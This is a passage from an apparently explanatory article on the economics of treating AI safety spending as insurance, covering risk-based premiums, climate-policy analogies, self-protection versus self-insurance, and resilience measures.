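A federal backstop can compensate far more victims than any private scheme, but it can also make developers less careful if it is free. Refusing to create one doesn't fully solve this problem, since governments usually help after a disaster anyway. Trout has proposed that the government charge developers a premium based on their risk. To cover the $4.5 trillion that the developer in the base example can't pay, a fair premium would be $45 billion a year, or $40.5 billion if it adopted the measure. This would give the developer the same incentive as Weil's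 punitive damages, but without having to wait for a smaller accident. A premium that large might put the company out of business, which would be the right outcome if its products were worth less to society than the risk they created.

Governments have rarely managed to charge for risk in this way. American nuclear operators and terrorism insurers pay essentially flat rates, and the federal flood insurance programme has struggled to set accurate prices. For AI, officials would also need to estimate the chance of catastrophe and be able to defend that estimate against a company with billions of dollars at stake.

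No fund could compensate anyone for human extinction, because there would be no survivors to pay and no courts to award damages. Trout accepts that an insurance premium for that risk would really be a tax to discourage dangerous development and raise money for safety work. A direct safety rule or a limit on trials can also reduce the risk, because it applies before a disaster and doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay.

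## Whether safety spending is cheap insurance

People also describe safety measures themselves as insurance, figuratively, meaning that society accepts a small, certain loss to avoid an uncertain but ruinous one.

Several writers justify AI safety spending as a form of insurance. Growiec and Prettner write in a summary of their model that "even low-probability catastrophic outcomes justify large investments" in safety research. Some commentators have explained Jones's model as an insurance calculation. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death over ten years is worth $10,000 a year, which is also the fair premium for a $10 million life insurance policy over that period. Jackson describes resilience to AI accidents as a hedge against uncertainty about the AI race.

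In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee compares AI safety with national defence, another form of protection that people pay for and hope not to need. By Lee's figures, the United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military and $0.1 billion on AI safety. Lee argues that this makes sense only if the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the risk the military guards against.

A safety rule makes a death less likely but, unlike life insurance, pays the family nothing if someone dies anyway. Comparing safety spending to insurance can hide this important difference while making the spending sound familiar and prudent.

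### The climate precedent

Economists compared climate policy to insurance long before AI became a policy issue. Manne and Richels's *Buying greenhouse insurance* (1991) is an early example. Christiansen (2014) reported in *White House issues critical warning of climate change's economic cost* that President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers called controlling greenhouse gas emissions a form of "climate insurance" that year. Grist quotes Martin Weitzman describing climate policy as "buying insurance for the planet against extreme outcomes".

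Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, examined how much this insurance might be worth. He compared three probability distributions for how far the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. All three had a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, but the chance of exceeding 10°C was 1.4% with a fat tail, 0.1% with an intermediate tail, and less than one in a million with a thin tail. In his examples, the main reason to limit greenhouse gases was to avoid the hottest outcomes, so the right amount to spend depended on the part of the distribution that scientists knew least about.

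Weitzman admitted in a footnote that preventing climate catastrophe was "not exactly 'insurance' in the traditional sense". Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely, but nothing can restore the planet after one.

### Paying more than the expected loss

In its strongest form, the insurance argument can justify measures that fail the expected-cost test. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that criticises climate policy, gives the example of a homeowner who pays $600 a year for fire insurance that covers an expected loss of $500. The homeowner loses $100 a year on average, but the purchase is rational because a fire would be so hard to bear. The World Economic Forum's *Would we benefit from climate insurance?* (2015) makes the same point in defence of climate policy, calling it "plainly absurd" to value life insurance without considering the buyer's risk aversion. By this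 reasoning, an AI rule could be worthwhile even if it cost somewhat more than the expected loss it prevented.

How much risk aversion raises the value of preventing a loss depends on how large the loss is compared with everything society has. Suppose the $5 trillion loss in the base example is 5% of world output and falls evenly on everyone, and the risk-aversion parameter η is 2. Preventing $5 billion of expected loss is then worth about $5.3 billion. If the catastrophe instead destroyed half of world output, preventing each dollar of expected loss would be worth about $2. Risk aversion therefore adds little to the case for preventing a $5 trillion loss shared by the whole world, but it adds more if the loss falls on one country or a few million people.

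Ordinary insurers spread losses. In a 2013 article for the Cato Institute, Litterman explains that fires are mostly unrelated to each other, so the price of fire insurance depends on average damage. A climate catastrophe would hurt almost everyone at once, so the price of avoiding it should include an extra amount for society's risk aversion. The same applies to a global AI catastrophe, which would also hurt almost everyone at once.

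### Insurance, self-insurance and self-protection

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways to deal with a possible loss. *Risk and Choice* (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) describes Ehrlich and Becker's article as the first rigorous economic analysis of spending to make a loss less likely.

| Type of protection | What it does | AI examples | What happens after a catastrophe |
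|---|---|---|---|
| Market insurance | Pays money if the loss happens | Liability policies, catastrophe bonds | The insurer or bondholders pay |
| Self-insurance | Makes the loss smaller | Backups, spare hospital capacity, manual controls for a power grid | The damage is smaller than it would have been |
| Self-protection | Makes the loss less likely | Testing before release, security against theft, waiting periods | The measure pays nothing, and the damage is as large as before |

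Most AI safety rules are self-protection. The safety frameworks that California and New York require, for example, are meant mainly to prevent catastrophes. Resilience measures, which help society withstand and recover from an accident, are self-insurance. Some measures are both. Incident reporting can prevent a second accident and warn other companies in time to limit the damage from the first.

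AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds whose cost to each developer would depend partly on its safety practices, so that market insurance would also encourage self-protection.

Countries often can't buy insurance against their largest risks. For this reason, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends the two non-market alternatives, self-insurance and self-protection, to national security. A government worried about an AI catastrophe is in much the same position, because a $5 trillion loss is far beyond what insurers could pay. It has to decide how much to spend on making the catastrophe less likely (self-protection) and how much on making it less damaging (self-insurance).

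### Why caution doesn't always favour prevention

Suppose a person has 100 and faces a 20% chance of losing 50. For 5, the person can cut that chance to 8%.

| | Without prevention | With prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss | 20% | 8% |
| Wealth if the loss doesn't happen | 100 | 95 |
| Wealth if it does | 50 | 45 |
| Expected wealth | 90 | 91 |

Prevention raises expected wealth from 90 to 91, but it lowers the worst outcome from 50 to 45, because the person may pay for it and suffer the loss anyway. Full insurance at a fair price would cost 10 and leave the person with 90 whatever happened. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) quotes Ehrlich and Becker's explanation that "unlike insurance, self-protection does not redistribute income" from good outcomes to bad ones.

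Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that a more risk-averse person may spend less on prevention than a less risk-averse one. The table below gives the most that people with different levels of risk aversion would pay in this example for full insurance and for the cut from 20% to 8%.

| Risk aversion (η) | Most they would pay for full insurance | Most they would pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|
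| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 25.3 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 40.3 | 4.8 |

As risk aversion rises, people would pay more and more for insurance, but the amount they would pay for prevention peaks at about 9.3, when η is a little above 3, and then falls. Someone with an η of 10 would refuse to pay even 5, because the possible fall from 50 to 45 matters more to them than the lower chance of loss. But economists usually estimate η to be between 1.5 and 4, and everyone in that range would pay well over 5. The Dionne and Eeckhoudt result is a good reason not to assume that caution favours prevention, but it doesn't show that ordinary cautious people should reject prevention.

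In Dionne and Eeckhoudt's example, risk aversion increases spending on prevention only if the loss has less than a 50% chance of happening. Gollier and colleagues explain that the variance of wealth is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the loss, and is largest when p is one half. Lowering p therefore makes the outcome more predictable when p is below one half, but lowering it from 90% to 80% makes the outcome less predictable.

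*Paying to Improve Your Chances* (McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1991) distinguishes between spending on risk reduction that resembles insurance and spending that resembles gambling. Paying to avoid a small chance of a bad outcome is like insurance, and more risk-averse people pay more for it. Paying for a small chance of escaping a likely disaster is more like buying a lottery ticket. The probability that separates the two depends on the people and outcomes involved, so it isn't always one half.

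For AI, this distinction means that the insurance comparison fits best if the danger is fairly unlikely, as in the base example, and worst if disaster is probable. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly cause a survivable catastrophe can still have a strong case for a safety rule, but it should rest on how much the rule lowers the expected loss. Risk aversion may even count against the rule.

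Timing can change the result too. In the example, the person pays for prevention in the same period as the possible loss. Gollier and colleagues describe a later model by Mario Menegatti in which people pay first and face the danger afterwards. Spending on prevention then works much like saving for a bad year, so people who save more when the future is uncertain also spend more on prevention. Menegatti's model fits a one-off investment in security before AI becomes dangerous better than a rule whose costs continue every year.

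### Extinction and survivable disasters

The argument about the worst outcome is weak when that outcome is human extinction. A person who survives a disaster with 45 is worse off than one who survives with 50. But a person who dies with 95 unspent is no worse off than one who dies with 100, unless they care about what their heirs receive. Extinction would leave no heirs, so money saved by not trying to prevent it would be worthless to everyone.

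Greater risk aversion does favour prevention when paying for it doesn't make the worst outcome worse. Suppose the 20% chance is now a chance of death, and death is as bad as having nothing. A person who values every dollar equally would pay up to $13 of their $100 to cut the chance to 8%. A more risk-averse person, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, would pay up to $24. Gollier and colleagues use the term "fear of ruin" for the underlying measure of how much people would pay for a slightly smaller chance of losing everything. Economists use almost the same formula for the value of a statistical life.

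Cook and Graham studied how people value insurance and protection for irreplaceable things, which have no perfect substitute on the market. Protection against such a loss can be very valuable even when insurance, which pays only money, is useless.

For survivable disasters, the worst outcome matters again, because people would need money to repair the damage and care for the injured after a cyberattack or a pandemic. But a cheap rule would hardly reduce what they had left. In the base example, it adds $2 billion to a $5 trillion loss.

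A long halt to AI development, however, could leave the world poorer after a catastrophe. If a halt cost 3% of world output and a catastrophe then destroyed 20% anyway, perhaps because a country that didn't take part caused it, the world would be left with 77% of its output instead of 80%. It might also lack AI tools that would have helped it recover. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's warning is therefore most relevant to expensive measures against disasters that people would survive.

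### What "cheap" means

The rule in the base example costs $2 billion and guards against a $5 trillion loss, so its premium is only 0.04% of the loss. Whether that is cheap depends on p × r, the amount by which the rule lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe. The premium is a good price if p × r is 0.1% and a bad one if it is 0.01%, even though it is the same small share of the loss in both cases.

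A better measure is the cost of removing one dollar of expected loss.

| Purchase | Cost per year | Expected loss removed per year | Cost per dollar of expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire insurance | $600 | $500 | $1.20 |
| Base rule, p × r = 0.1% | $2 billion | $5 billion | $0.40 |
| Base rule, p × r = 0.01% | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.00 |

The rule is a much better buy than fire insurance at 40 cents, but a very bad one at $4 unless the loss is so severe that preventing a dollar of it is worth more than $4. With an η of 2, only a catastrophe that destroyed more than three-quarters of world output would be that severe.

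Critics of climate policy have applied the same test. *Are Climate Change Mitigation Policies Like a Form of Insurance?* (2014) describes a household that pays 3.4% of its income to guard against a very unlikely loss, fifty years from now, of 20% of a year's income, and concludes that the premium is "way too high". The payment would be fair only if the loss had a 17% chance of happening and the policy were certain to prevent it.

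The criticism is sound, but it compares only this premium with this loss. If a catastrophe would take everything the household had, the same payment would be fair at a 3.4% chance of catastrophe, or at a lower chance if the household counted future years' income. So the test can also support a large premium. Under this test, though, nobody can call a measure cheap without estimating how much risk it removes.

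### When nobody guarantees the cover

Lesser, in *False Security*, objects that climate "insurance", unlike fire insurance, doesn't promise to pay a known amount. People don't know exactly which disaster they are insuring against, how much damage it would do, or whether their premiums will reduce the risk at all.

AI safety rules have the same weakness. The rule in the base example removes only a tenth of the risk, so it is equivalent to a $5 trillion policy from an insurer that honours one claim in ten. An ordinary buyer would object to such an insurer, but the policy is still good value at $2 billion because its expected benefit is $5 billion.

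An even less reliable policy can be worth buying if it costs little enough. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* argues that weak rules can do little about misaligned AI, though compulsory testing has a small chance of catching a catastrophic fault. A reporting rule that costs $120 million a year and guards against the catastrophe in the base example would pay for itself if it removed 0.24% of the risk. A rule that weak would be as unreliable as an insurer that honours about one claim in 400. Unreliability is therefore a reason to insist on a low cost, and some current laws probably cost little enough.

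The objection is more serious when the advocate can't say what the money would buy. A reader of Lee's letter replied that the military knows how to turn money into weapons and training, but that it isn't clear how to buy AI safety. Lee answered by imagining a military whose enemies have built drone swarms that destroy all its tanks and ships. Lee argued that even if nobody knew how to stop the drones, the military would be foolish to cut its budget. Lee added that if extra safety spending has a 50% chance of working as well as spending on familiar risks, and otherwise does nothing, it should be at least half as effective on average.

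Lee's arithmetic is right, but the 50% is a guess, and the calculation would support almost any budget if the advocate could choose that number freely. The drone example is a good argument for paying researchers to look for a defence, but a weaker one for a law that makes every company adopt an untested defence. Even if AI were as dangerous as war, the two budgets Lee compares should be equal only if another dollar reduced both dangers by about the same amount.

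### A premium without a limit

Nobody would pay $300,000 to insure a house worth $250,000. When the loss is human extinction, the insurance argument has no obvious limit on spending, because an advocate can always increase the estimated loss by counting more future generations. Growiec and Prettner describe the spending their model supports as "really massive".

The ordinary cost-benefit analysis that Shulman and Thornley recommend limits the premium to what people alive today would pay. That limit can still be high, as the example with a 20% chance of death shows. Spending is also limited by how much each additional dollar reduces the risk. Suppose the first $2 billion spent on safety removes a tenth of the risk in the base example, and the next $2 billion removes another 3%. The first amount prevents $5 billion of expected loss, but the second prevents $1.5 billion, which is less than it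 costs. Society should stop after the first $2 billion, even though most of the risk remains and the total loss is still enormous.

To cast doubt on the insurance argument, Lesser also asks why society shouldn't insure itself against asteroids, drug-resistant bacteria and hostile AI as well as climate change. But governments already pay to track asteroids and prepare for pandemics, and they should pay for protection against AI too if it passes the same price test.

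Most imagined disasters would fail that test. If a disaster costing $5 trillion has a yearly chance of one in a million, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk prevents $500,000 of expected loss a year. Spending $2 billion on it would be 4,000 times too much. An advocate could try to justify the measure by inventing a larger loss, but that leads to Pascal's mugging. The test works only if people give evidence for both the probability and the size of each disaster.

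Lesser's question about who chooses is harder to answer. China might worry most about asteroids and India about pandemics, and there is no world government to decide. Each country can still pay for the measures that pass the test for its own citizens, but this leaves out measures worthwhile only when several countries share the cost.

### Who pays and who is protected

A homeowner who buys fire insurance is also the one who collects on it, but developers and their customers pay for AI rules that also protect people who have never used the product. Lesser similarly complains that climate policy raises energy prices for poor people now to protect future generations who may be richer.

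The complaint has less force for AI if the danger is likely to come within a decade or two, since most of the people paying would also be protected. It still applies to old or ill people, who may lose more from delayed medical treatments than they gain from safer AI. For them, the comparison with insurance suggests a bargain they have not made. A tax-funded fire brigade is a better comparison, because everyone has to contribute and some people benefit more than others.

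A country may also pay for a rule that mostly benefits other countries. Suppose that the United States pays the whole $2 billion cost of the base rule but would suffer only a quarter of the $5 trillion loss. The rule then saves Americans $1.25 billion a year, so it fails the test for the United States alone but easily passes for the world. The United States could agree with other countries to share the cost, or its citizens could decide to give weight to foreigners' losses too.

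*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* estimates how much concern for people abroad might add to the case for safety spending. It treats AI safety as a public good that protects about eight billion people, and uses foreign aid budgets to measure how much a country values those outside its borders. Including them raises the best level of spending from 1.8% of GDP to 4%. The 1.8% matches Jones's rough estimate, which is too high as a yearly figure. But the same proportional increase would still more than double the United States' benefit from the base rule, enough for the rule to pass for that country alone.

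### Resilience as the better purchase

The person who has 100 could instead spend the 5 on making the loss smaller. Suppose backups would cut the loss from 50 to 20 but leave its chance at 20%. Expected wealth would be 91, the same as with prevention, but the worst outcome would be 75 rather than 45. A risk-averse person should therefore prefer the backups.

The same reasoning applies to the base example. A $2 billion resilience programme that would reduce the catastrophe's damage by a tenth prevents $5 billion of expected loss a year, as the safety rule does. If the catastrophe happens, the programme leaves society almost $500 billion better off, while the safety rule leaves it $2 billion worse off. Resilience is therefore much closer to what most people mean by insurance.

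Jackson argues for resilience on practical grounds. Some accidents are probably inevitable in complex systems, so a country that relies only on prevention will be poorly prepared when one happens. Resilience depends more on how companies and public services use AI than on how developers build it, so households, firms, cities and national governments can all contribute. Jackson's precedents include civil defence and the preparations for terrorism after the September 11 attacks. Companies have plenty of room to improve. In a 2026 survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms already using AI said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

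Resilience can also work regardless of who caused the accident. An American safety rule may do little about a model built abroad, but a hospital that can run without its computers is protected against a foreign model, a criminal and a faulty software update. Resilience brings benefits even in years without a catastrophe, which makes its effects easier to measure.

These advantages disappear if nobody survives. Backups and spare hospital beds are also of little use against a permanent loss of control over AI, because there may be no chance to recover afterward. Of Ehrlich and Becker's three types, only prevention helps much against these outcomes. Refuges might count as self-insurance against near-extinction, but they would save very few people.

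For other disasters, the best policy is usually a mixture of prevention and measures that limit the damage. *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy* (Kane and Shogren, 2000) points out that how people adapt to climate risk affects the costs and benefits of reducing emissions, and that policymakers often neglect this. In the base example, if resilience measures cut the possible loss from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion, the safety rule prevents $2.5 billion of expected loss a year and is still worth its $2 billion cost. If they cut the possible loss to $1.5 trillion, the rule prevents only $1.5 billion a year and is no longer worth its cost. An analyst who evaluates each measure as if the other didn't exist may therefore recommend too much of both.

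Measures that limit the damage from accidents can also make people less careful to prevent them. A developer that expects hospitals and power companies to cope with its mistakes may spend less on avoiding them. Making the developer liable for the remaining damage reduces this problem if the developer can afford to pay.

### When the comparison helps

The insurance comparison is most useful for showing that safety spending can be worthwhile even if no catastrophe happens, just as insuring a house can be sensible even if it never burns down. In the base example, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the government does nothing and 91% with the rule. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence about whether the rule worked or was worth its cost.

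Comparing safety spending to insurance misleads when it suggests that someone will pay for the damage. A law that requires testing before release does not provide compensation for victims, spare hospital beds or a way to restart a power grid, and the legislature may need to pay for those separately. The comparison also misleads when advocates use it to justify a long halt to AI development. People buy fire insurance at a known price for cover they can enforce in court, whereas a halt could cost several per cent of output and might fail to protect anyone if another country kept going.
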